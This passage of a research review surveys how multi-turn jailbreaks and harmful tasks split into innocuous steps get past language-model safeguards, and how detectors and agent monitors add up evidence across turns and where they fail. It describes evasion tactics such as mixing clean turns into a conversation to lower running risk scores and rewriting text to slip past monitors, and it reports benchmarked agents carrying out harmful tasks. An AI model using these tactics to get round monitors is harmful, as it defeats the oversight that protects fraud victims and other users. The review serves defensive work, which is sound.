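Letting the model reason for longer helped only a little, so it probably didn't lack the ability to think before answering. The critics helped much more, though the model then served harmless users slightly worse in the medical conversations. Roughly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. These figures aren't comparable with TRACE's, because the attackers differed and Belaire and colleagues also count an attempt to help the attacker as a failure. Their simulated attackers eventually ask for the harmful information directly, so this study doesn't test true task splitting either. *THRD* (2026) avoids training and combines several risk signals as the conversation proceeds.

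### What frontier laboratories report

OpenAI and Anthropic now test their models in multi-turn conversations, and OpenAI has said it also trains its models for them. In May 2026, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it interprets a later request. In tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The work covers only these two subjects for now, but OpenAI may extend it to areas like biology and cybersecurity.

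OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests that come closer to the problem of split-up tasks. They use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. Astra did better than its predecessor on every set of these conversations. This is good evidence that a large model can improve at connecting messages, but a person's distress or anger may show more clearly in a conversation than a fraudster's plan does.

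OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. These attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, and Astra still resisted them better than earlier models did. A model passes a series of attempts only if it resists all of them, so one that resists 95% of independent attempts would pass a series of ten only about 60% of the time. The tests left out the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, so the improvement comes from the model itself. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from following the conversation and how much from general resistance to jailbreaks.

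OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The model can therefore respond differently to identical conversations depending on whether the user is flagged, which would not be possible if it were trained on the conversation alone.

Anthropic's results are more mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. However, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved its behaviour in both kinds of test, much as a general instruction at the start helped the agents in *SEAM*. Mythos 5.1 also accepted claims of authorization it could not verify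 somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, which is a weakness in cases like the supplier fraud.

Other Claude models show smaller changes. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to reflect new adversarial behaviour. Overall, the model performed about as well on the safeguards tests as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, but sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than was desirable when the aim was to reduce the harm of a risky activity.

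Results from outside tests are easier to compare. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, covers the safeguards of 54 models. In November 2026, it estimated that a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of obtaining help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon. The figures combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so we can't tell from them whether one model follows a conversation better than the other.

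## How do detectors outside the model add up evidence over many turns?

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and run a separate detector beside it. The detector may be a guard model, a small classifier or a simple formula, but it has to turn a whole dialogue into one decision. The main designs differ in what they do with the earlier turns:

| Design | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
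| Score each turn and take the highest | Any single suspicious message | Relations between turns |
| Score a sliding window of recent turns | Relations between neighbouring turns | Steps further apart than the window |
| Read the full transcript | Everything in the dialogue | Speed and money |
| Compress the dialogue first | Something from every turn, at low cost | Whatever the compression leaves out, sometimes all the replies |
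| Keep a running risk score | Weak signals that persist | The content behind the scores |

In the supplier fraud, an ordinary office request gets the highest single-turn score. A window of four user messages would contain the whole fraud if the requests came one after another, but one unrelated question between them would push the first step out.

### Checking every turn compounds false alarms

A detector that scores a conversation by its highest-scoring turn flags the conversation whenever it flags any turn. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent. It then flags 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99^20) and 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations. Wrongly flagging only 1% of 20-turn conversations would require a per-turn error rate of about 0.05%, and the higher threshold needed to reach that rate would miss more attacks.

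In practice, errors on different turns are rarely independent. A novelist writing about a poisoning may set off the detector several times in the same conversation, so the false alarms fall on fewer people. With a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, the rate for 20 turns could range from 1%, if the errors always coincided, to 20%, if they never did.

Earlier turns can reduce the problem by making a message easier to interpret. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a detector that compares each text with typical harmful and harmless examples. When it scored each message alone and flagged a conversation if any message was flagged, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. When it scored all of the user's messages so far together, these figures fell to 22.0% and 4.2%. The attacks in this test use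 word-substitution codes and spread their instructions over several messages, so history probably helps more here than it usually would. A false-positive rate of 22% is still far too high for most services.

Another remedy is a statistical test that limits false alarms over a whole run. *CURA* (2026) describes one for agents that operate a computer. The alarm tracks the stake of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each step that the run is going wrong. In a normal run, the bets don't make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance of the stake ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 10, at most 10% of normal runs will set it off, however long they last. The measured false-alarm rate was 9.7%, but this alarm caught fewer of the bad runs than a version with a fixed threshold.

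*E-valuator* (2025) also kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all its data sets. It points out that accurate probabilities at each step are not enough to guarantee this. Both methods look for agents that are failing at their task, so they would need separate tests on malicious users.

### Running scores can reward persistence

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) shows why averaging the scores of individual turns fails to add up evidence. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average is 0.5, whether there are two turns or twenty. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would never flag such a conversation, however long the suspicious behaviour continued.

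Corll's alternative looks for suspicious phrases in each turn, without using a language model, and calculates:

score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + bonuses

The detector adds bonuses when a conversation contains several kinds of suspicious phrase, when scores rise steadily, and when turns nearly repeat each other. If four turns each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase, the total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, above the threshold of 0.7. If only one turn out of four is suspicious and it scores 0.3, the total is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41, below the threshold.

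This formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations, nearly all of which were real chats. But Corll assembled most of the attacks from sentences that contained the kinds of phrase the detector looks for. The attacks in two other collections used innocuous language, and the formula caught none of them. An attacker can also lower the score by mixing in clean turns. If every turn scores 0.3, the total is 0.75, but if one turn in four is clean, the total falls to 0.64 and the detector doesn't flag the conversation.

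*SafeDream* (2026) uses a method from the 1950s called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each turn, the detector calculates:

new total = max(0, old total + risk − baseline)

The detector expresses each turn's risk as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of harm. The baseline is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose the baseline is −3 and every turn of an attack has a 20% risk, which is −1.39 in log-odds. Each turn adds the difference, 1.61, to the total, which passes an alarm level of 6 on the fourth turn. A turn with a 2% risk would lower the total by 0.89.

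If the baseline equals the harmless average, the total does not tend to fall in ordinary conversations, and chance fluctuations will eventually set off the alarm. A somewhat higher baseline makes these false alarms much rarer but slows detection.

Adding up scores can't expose a perfectly split task if the detector scores each turn on its own, so it has to use the earlier turns when scoring each new one.

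*THRD* does this, and its scores rise quickly during attacks. Most attack conversations score between 2 and 4 at the first turn, but 69% score above 4 by the second turn and 92% by the fourth. *THRD* concludes that avoiding false positives is harder than detecting attacks, partly because fewer than 3% of attacks go undetected at its lowest threshold. That low miss rate is weak evidence because a low threshold catches nearly everything, but the rising scores support the conclusion better.

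### Conversational Risk Accumulation combines three signals

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a running score called Conversational Risk Accumulation, or CRA. It tracks three signals:

- drift, or how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject;
- accumulation, or how much sensitive information the model has revealed about each person or organization;
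- compliance, or whether the model is refusing less often than before.

Each signal is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the default formula is:

CRA = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

The accumulation signal grows faster as a profile nears completion. If the model has revealed half of one person's details, all equally sensitive, the signal is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, and it reaches 1 only when the profile is complete. With drift at 0.3, accumulation at 0.4 and compliance at 0.5, the combined score is 0.105 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.385, below the suggested warning level of 0.45.

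The fixed formula worked poorly. On 240 test conversations of equal length, half of them harmful, its AUC was 0.598, barely better than guessing. For attacks that gather information about a person, the AUC was 0.159, so the formula usually ranked the harmless conversation as riskier than the harmful one. The harmless versions were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places.

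Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, which takes the three signals and five other measurements as input after each turn. Its AUC was 0.993, but this fell to 0.829 when they built the conversations from reworded templates, because the network had relied partly on recognizing the original ones. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack scored 0.919 with both the original and the reworded templates.

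GPT-4o-mini scored a perfect 1.000 on both versions when it read the full transcripts, so the main argument for CRA-Net is that it needs less computation. Even that advantage is doubtful. The network itself needs only a fraction of a millisecond, but computing its signals took 73 milliseconds per turn, while a small Llama Guard model read a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds.

The supplier fraud would probably get a low CRA score because it stays on one subject, the model reveals little sensitive information, and there are no refusals to wear down.

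### Summarizing each turn before comparing them

Reading a full transcript with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, takes a lot of computation because the transformer compares every token with every other. A transcript of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, which requires about 38 million comparisons per layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reduces this computation by working in two stages.

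A language model with 278 million parameters first reads each message separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer for all 24 messages. It summarizes each message as a list of 768 numbers and keeps a similar list for every token. A smaller model then compares the summaries with one another and can look back at individual tokens when a summary isn't enough. It outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

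Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.9394.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages only | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Two-stage detector, summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
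| Two-stage detector, with access to tokens | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Averaging the summaries instead of comparing them lowered recall by 16.5 percentage points, even though the same model read the messages in both cases. This is good evidence that relations between turns matter. Letting the detector look back at individual tokens mainly reduced false alarms.

The lead over Claude is less informative because Hu and colleagues trained their detector on 98,626 conversations and generated more than half of the test attacks themselves, mostly in styles that also appear in the training data. If 1% of a service's conversations were jailbreaks, about three of every four flags would be wrong at the same recall and false-positive rate.

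The test also contains little task splitting. Only 94 of the 5,856 attacks come from a collection that breaks requests into harmless-looking parts, and Hu and colleagues don't report a separate result for them. Their training data includes 2,095 split tasks, but a conversation in it counts as a jailbreak only if one of the assistant's replies contains harmful content. By that rule, the supplier fraud would count as safe. The detector also keeps only the last 24 messages, so it can lose the early steps of a long task.

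### Compressing the dialogue into a list

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) compresses much more aggressively. It throws away all the assistant's replies and gives the guard model a list of the user's messages. On a benchmark of 2,037 multi-turn attacks, this cut the average input from more than 3,000 tokens to about 175. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, once with full dialogues and once with each list format:

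| Guard model | Recall, full dialogue | Recall, bulleted list | Recall, numbered list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

Compression into a bulleted list helped Qwen3Guard a great deal, but compression into a numbered list with the same words harmed it. Such a large difference suggests that the models were reacting partly to the format. The 93.8% is also hard to judge because the benchmark results include no false-positive rate. Kim measured false positives using Llama Guard, on only 93 harmless conversations from another data set.

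Discarding the model's replies saves the most tokens, but it can remove decisive evidence. The replies may show that the model has begun to comply or, in the supplier fraud, whose name is on the new account.

### Judging each reply together with the conversation

Anthropic's newer classifier keeps the replies. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), this exchange classifier first reads the user's prompt and then checks the model's answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time with the conversation for context. This cost 50% more computing than the earlier pair of separate filters, so Anthropic looked for savings elsewhere:

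| System | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

In the third system, a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag only leads to a check by the larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the activations Claude has already computed. The probe passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the decision then depends on a weighted average of the probe's score and the larger classifier's, with 55% of the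 weight on the probe's.

Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. It also reports that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The improvement is smaller compared with the separate filters in the table, which refused 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems before it. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the three newer systems reliably.

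The probe scores every token, so false alarms could compound within a long answer. Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token can't trigger a refusal, and uses a running average when the probe is deployed.

Training also has to account for harmful exchanges that begin harmlessly. The label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would teach the probe to score the harmless opening as harmful. Anthropic instead gives more weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest. If one token scores 2 and another −4, the second gets about 0.25% of the weight.

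These tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a harmful answer is usually recognizable once the meaning of the question is clear. They don't show how well the method would work on a fraud in which every answer is harmless on its own.

### Does a wider window help?

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of window size using GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to a prompt and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how similar its gradient is to the average for known harmful prompts.

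Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to windows of one or more user messages and took the highest score in each conversation. They compared 537 human-written multi-turn attacks with 2,000 real chats of similar length from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They also tested 149 successful attacks from an automated system that escalates gradually and repeated the main test with a second model.

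| User messages in the window | AUC, human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, automated escalation, Llama 3.1 8B | AUC, human attacks, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, the detector was worse at catching the human attacks when its window was wider. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 51% of them when it read one message at a time and 32% when it read the whole history. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless messages diluting the signal from the suspicious one. One-message windows also had a higher AUC than the full history in conversations with seven or more user messages (0.862 against 0.741).

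This is consistent with the rule that extra steps never hurt the best possible detector. GradSafe reduces all the text in a window to one number, using a reference built from single prompts, and can't ignore the irrelevant parts. The two-stage detector, which learned from whole conversations, can give some messages more weight than others.

The result also depends on the model. On Qwen, the full history worked best, although every setting performed close to chance. On the automated attacks, the detector ranked successful jailbreaks below ordinary chats when it used wider windows. These attacks use neutral, formal language, and the harmful content typically appears in the model's replies, which the detector doesn't read.

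### Unrealistic harmless conversations make detectors look better

Sheta and colleagues first tested GradSafe against 183 harmless conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking and travel. With a three-message window, the AUC was 0.98 against these synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real chats. The threshold that worked best with the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones.

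Real chats contain role-play, emotional language and questions about sensitive subjects. Some of the WildChat conversations also contained jailbreak attempts, so a few of the supposed false alarms were probably correct. The synthetic conversations were shorter, mostly two turns, which gave the detector fewer chances to make a mistake. But errors compounding over turns can't be the main reason for the difference, because the false-positive rate still rose from 15.3% to 90.7% when the detector scored each conversation once, as a whole.

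Differences in length can make a useless detector look perfect. In one public data set that Mishra and colleagues examined, every gradually escalating attack had three user turns and every other conversation had one, so counting turns gave an AUC of 1. When they compared the same attacks with ordinary three-turn chats, the fixed CRA formula had an AUC of 0.083. Everyday conversations change subject more than these attacks do, which raises the formula's risk score.

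The choice of calibration data matters even when the type of detector stays the same. Mishra and colleagues set each threshold to catch 90% of the attacks in a validation set, then ran CRA-Net on about 1,000 ordinary chats. According to the paper's text, CRA-Net flagged 11.6% of the chats when trained and calibrated on the original conversations, and 20.0% when trained and calibrated on the reworded ones. However, one table gives 0% for the original conversations, so the size of the change is uncertain.

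In a later experiment with five types of attack, CRA-Net flagged 80% of ordinary chats at the threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks. Mishra and colleagues then chose the threshold using the ordinary chats, which reduced false positives to 5% or less but lowered the share of attacks caught to 64%.

The variant that ignores the type of attack reportedly did much better. Raising its threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 supposedly cut false positives from 100% to zero and increased the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100%. A higher threshold can't catch more attacks in the same test, so these figures can't all be right.

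Thresholds can also fail on new attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested CRA-Net on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns. Its AUC was good, at 0.919, but with the threshold set on the synthetic data, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.8% of the chats. A provider can run a detector on its own traffic and adjust the threshold to get the false-positive rate it wants. Finding out how many attacks the new threshold misses is harder, because that requires realistic attacks whose outcome the provider already knows.

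## Can the harm be caught while an agent is at work?

A detector for chats can be useful even if it flags a conversation after the last message, because the provider can still review the account. An agent's actions are often harder to undo. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, a flag one step later is too late to prevent the leak.

A monitor can also stop an agent too early. The supplier fraud starts with a request to list the month's invoices, and stopping the agent there would block honest clerks too. The best time to stop it is probably between the change of bank details and the payment, when the suspicious combination is visible and the money hasn't moved.

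*TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of manipulative conversations with tool-using agents, suggests that blocking an agent's actions can also disrupt harmless work. Its stricter guard blocked 21% to 58% of the data-changing tool calls in adversarial conversations, depending on the agent's model, but also 18% to 38% of those in harmless ones. Some of these blocks were justified, but the guard lowered every model's score on harmless tasks, including Claude Opus 4.8's from 93% to 85%. A milder guard blocked at most 6% of the data-changing calls in harmless conversations, but only 5% to 25% in adversarial ones.

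### The harm window

Most tests of monitors give credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful run. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also measure when the first flag comes. Their benchmark, built at the University of Oxford, marks three points in each harmful run:

- the evidence onset, when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself;
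- the goal onset, when it commits to the user's overall harmful goal;
- the execution onset, which is the first tool call from that point on.

The harm window runs from when evidence of harm first appears (the evidence onset) to when the harmful action begins (the execution onset). A monitor's timing is counted as correct only if its first flag falls inside this window.

In one example, a user wants to steal a company's financial data, and the run has 72 messages, numbered from 0. At message 14, the agent drafts an email meant to trick employees into revealing their passwords. A flag at this point is early, because an unsent draft harms nobody. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects passwords and logs in with them. At message 67, it commits to sending the stolen data to the user's outside address. The window closes with the tool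 call at message 68, so a flag at message 71 is late.

A flag earns either full credit or none. A flag at message 67 earns as much as one at message 25, although by message 67 employees have lost their passwords and an intruder has been inside the company's systems. A flag at message 14 earns nothing, although many providers would be glad to stop the run there. The score therefore measures how well a monitor matches one definition of good timing rather than how much harm it would prevent.

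### What the monitors caught, and when

The decomposition attacks come from DecomposedHarm, an existing dataset of 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks, each split into requests. A harmful task has between three and thirteen requests, typically seven. The dataset contains only the user's messages, so Pramod and colleagues had Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open model from Google, write the agent's replies, its tool calls and the simulated results. They made a second version of each harmful run with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. Claude Opus 5 then marked the evidence onset in each harmful run without being told the user's goal.

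The monitors in the table are all Gemma with different prompts. They rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and are allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor does | AUC | Recall | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Reads everything and judges the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
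| Reads everything and judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 26.0% |
| Extracts evidence first, then judges it | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 35.9% |

Comparing the first and third monitors gives the clearest measure of what context adds, because both judge the agent's action and differ mainly in how much they read. More context raised recall by 16 percentage points. Mixing in harmless requests lowered any monitor's recall by at most five points, so the unrelated steps did little to hide the harm.

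The fourth monitor makes two calls to the model. The first picks out at least five quotations that bear on the agent's behaviour, and the second scores them using only those quotations and the user's first message. This may improve timing because the score has to rest on something specific the agent has done. But when Qwen3.6 27B was the monitor, this method did slightly worse than judging the current action directly (48% against 51%).

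The first timing column uses the threshold that gave the best result on the test runs, which a provider couldn't know in advance. For the second, Pramod and colleagues set the threshold on a random tenth of the harmless runs, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 500 such splits. By this measure, a monitor that reads one message at a time has better timing than one that reads everything and judges the current action. Context still helps to find attacks, but its advantage in timing depends on a well-chosen threshold.

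More capable models didn't time their flags much better. Ten models judged the agent's current action with access to the full record, and each placed its first flag inside the window in 43% to 56% of the main decomposition runs. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did so in 47% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 49%. Asking monitors to reason step by step didn't reliably improve detection. With four older prompts, it made Qwen3.6's output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered its AUC.

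What the monitor judges matters even more for prompt injection, in which something the agent reads, such as an email, contains a hidden instruction that redirects the agent. The benchmark includes 2,828 such runs, and all of them contain a hidden instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. The monitor that judged the tasks together had an AUC of 0.521, close to chance, while the one that judged the agent's current action reached 0.985. A provider that wants one monitor for both kinds of attack has a good reason to have it judge actions.

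### Are the early flags mistakes?

Late flags were rare, at 3% of harmful runs or fewer. Nearly all the flags outside the window came before it opened.

Part of the problem is how flags are counted. The monitor that judges the tasks together also scores the user's messages, and it often flags a request just before the agent agrees to it. The window always opens on a message from the agent, so these flags come one message too early to count. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on the agent's messages, the share of first flags inside the window rose from 17% to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that judges actions.

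Most of the remaining early flags were on preparatory steps. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, seven from each of three monitors, 18 were on steps such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target's credentials. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably a little late, and one was a plain error. Opening the window four messages earlier raises the share of first flags inside it by 14 to 27 percentage points, depending on the monitor.

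So a low timing score doesn't mean the attack would have succeeded. These early flags were all in harmful runs, and stopping the agent there would usually have prevented the harm. The false-positive rate counts interruptions to honest users separately. But an early flag has weaker evidence behind it, so a human reviewer might not be able to confirm it. The agent might also have refused the next step on its own.

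The low in-window rates are therefore less worrying than they look, but the true false-positive rate may be higher than the one measured. The harmless runs are ordinary multi-step tasks that don't seem designed to resemble the attacks. An employee running an authorized phishing exercise, for example, would draft the same message as an attacker, and a monitor that flags preparation would probably stop the employee too.

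### Flags on requests the agent refuses

One set of controls in the benchmark closely resembles the attacks. For 548 harmful runs, the researchers made copies that are identical up to the point where the agent refuses to continue. In one version, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it does nothing that counts as harmful.

The monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these runs on most models, far above the 10% budget. They flagged the preparation that came before the refusal, and almost never the refusal itself.

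The monitor that judges the tasks together did worse. It flagged 82% to 99% of the runs on the nine models where it had a usable threshold, and it typically rated the refusal message 8 or 9 out of 10 for suspicion. A refusal that mentions fraud may look like confirmation that fraud is the user's goal.

Whether these flags are errors depends on what the provider uses them for. Pramod and colleagues count them as false positives because the agent causes no harm, and each one takes up a reviewer's time. A flag meant to interrupt the agent also achieves nothing here. But the user did send a series of requests with a harmful goal, so the flag may be correct if the provider uses it to identify accounts for investigation.

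### What the benchmark leaves untested

A monitor that reads one message at a time can catch a surprising 78% of decomposition attacks, probably because many of the individual steps are harmful. In 60% of the labelled runs, the agent committed to a harmful action, such as logging in with stolen passwords, before it committed to the final goal. DecompBench deliberately excludes tasks with such steps. The formal definition used by Pramod and colleagues allows them, because it requires only that no single request achieves the whole goal.

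Claude found no concretely harmful action in another 105 of the 1,164 harmful runs, and the researchers left these out of the recall and timing figures. A model that read the supplier fraud without knowing its goal might also find nothing harmful, and that run would then have been left out too. The benchmark therefore gives little information about the tasks split most neatly into harmless-looking steps.

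A single Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and it knew the user's goal while writing the decomposition runs. This could have left clues for the monitors. In a check on 50 runs, removing the goal from Gemma's instructions only reduced the number flagged from 42 to 40.

The labels are also uncertain. When GPT-5.6 Sol marked the evidence onset in 40 of the same runs, it chose the same message as Claude in 27. Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. No person labelled the runs, although the researchers looked at a few labels when they examined the 21 early flags. The median window is only ten messages long, so even small labelling errors could matter.

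Providers would also need a false-positive rate much lower than 10%. With Gemma, the first three monitors in the table had no usable threshold at 2% for five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type, because too many harmless runs received the highest possible score.

The attackers in these runs never adapt to the monitor. In a small experiment, Gemma rewrote the text around the agent's actions and, in the injection runs, the hidden instruction to evade the monitors. This worked in at most 5 of 40 runs of either type, but Gemma couldn't change what the agent had already done. A real attacker who noticed that a step led to a block could choose a different step.

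### Training a guard to ask before it stops

A monitor that can only flag or stay silent must either act on weak evidence or wait. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a guard model a third option, pausing the task and asking for clarification.

Their training data marks the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping can still prevent the harm. This window opens earlier than the Oxford one, so it could include the draft of the deceptive email. The reward for each decision depends on how far the run has progressed:

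| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Step that breaks the rule, harm preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Later steps, before the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the supplier fraud, the guard could let the agent list the invoices and, when the bank details change, ask whether the supplier has confirmed the new ones. The question would delay an honest clerk by a few minutes. TRACE's rules don't include this option. But asking relies on an honest answer, and the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs often overcame a model's doubts with a false claim.

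Gu and colleagues also try to teach the guard when not to intervene. They pair each unsafe run they generate with a harmless one that differs in a single detail, such as the recipient or a permission. When the guard keeps raising the same kind of false alarm, it writes a rule explaining why such cases are harmless. A rule is kept only if it clears at least half of the false alarms it was based on and clears none of the known violations it is tested against.

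Across five benchmarks, the resulting 4-billion-parameter guard scored 53.0 on Youden's J, compared with 46.2 for the best earlier open guard. Youden's J is recall minus the false-positive rate, the difference that total variation distance limits. A score of 53 could mean 63% recall with 10% false positives, or 83% with 30%. Youden's J doesn't measure timing, so it can't show whether the rewards for each stage achieved their main purpose.

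### MT-AgentRisk and what its tasks contain

The agent itself might also learn to recognize dangerous combinations before anyone gives it a task. Li and colleagues developed a method for this, ToolShield, and tested it on their own benchmark, MT-AgentRisk.

The 365 tasks in MT-AgentRisk involve a file system, a web browser, a command line, a database or the note-taking service Notion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each harmful task as a sequence of two to seven messages, about three on average, using either addition or decomposition. Addition leaves the harmful task intact but hides it, for example by storing the harmful text in a file that the agent later uses. Decomposition divides the task into steps that look harmless. Only 30% of the sequences use decomposition, so most of the benchmark tests concealment over several turns rather than decomposition.

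The distinction made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an agent, which completed 73% of the addition tasks and 69% of the decomposition tasks. All six models completed more of the harmful tasks when the harm was spread over several messages:

| Attack success rate | One message | Several messages | Several messages, with ToolShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 71.8% | 21.9% |
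| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 39.7% | 21.1% |
| Seed-1.6 | 63.3% | 73.2% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.2% | 84.9% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1% | 78.1% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5% | 78.9% | 59.7% |

### How ToolShield prepares an agent

ToolShield doesn't change the model's weights. When a developer adds a new tool, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It reads the tool's documentation, works out which functions could cause harm, and writes test tasks, including some that combine the new tool with existing ones.
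2. It carries out these tasks in an isolated test environment.
3. It summarizes what happened in each test and draws a general safety lesson, whether it refused or went ahead.
4. It adds the lesson to a list, uses it to improve an existing entry, or skips it if the list already covers the point.

The developer then includes the finished list in the agent's instructions. The lists for all five tools total about 2,500 to 6,400 tokens. In principle, an agent with access to a payment system could learn from such a list to check any payment that follows a change of bank details. Xu's experiments suggested that monitors do much better when someone tells them which relation to check, and ToolShield is meant to find such relations automatically.

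On average, the lists lowered the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points, though the effect ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to 50 for Claude. On a sample of 100 tasks, Claude's attack success rate fell by 63 to 73 points whichever model had written the list, so its large gain doesn't depend much on having written its own. Weaker models therefore seem to have more trouble following the rules consistently than writing them.

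Simply reminding the agent about safety achieved at least half the improvement that ToolShield did for both Claude and Gemini, though the lessons from testing clearly helped further. On the same 100 tasks, generic safety instructions lowered the success rate of attacks on Claude from 88% to 42%, and ToolShield lowered it to 15%. For Gemini, generic instructions lowered the rate from 81% to 69%, and ToolShield lowered it to 57%.

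Li and colleagues also compared ToolShield with a monitor that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the record at every step. The monitor alone reduced the attack success rate to 16%, about the same as ToolShield, but cost nearly twice as much to run. Using both reduced the rate to 7%, evidently because the two methods miss different attacks.

Claude wrote both the attack sequences and its own list of lessons, so the lessons might suit the test unusually well. To check this, four human experts each split 25 harmful tasks by hand without seeing the benchmark's categories. Claude completed 93% of these tasks without ToolShield and 18% with it, so the lessons carry over to attacks that people devise.

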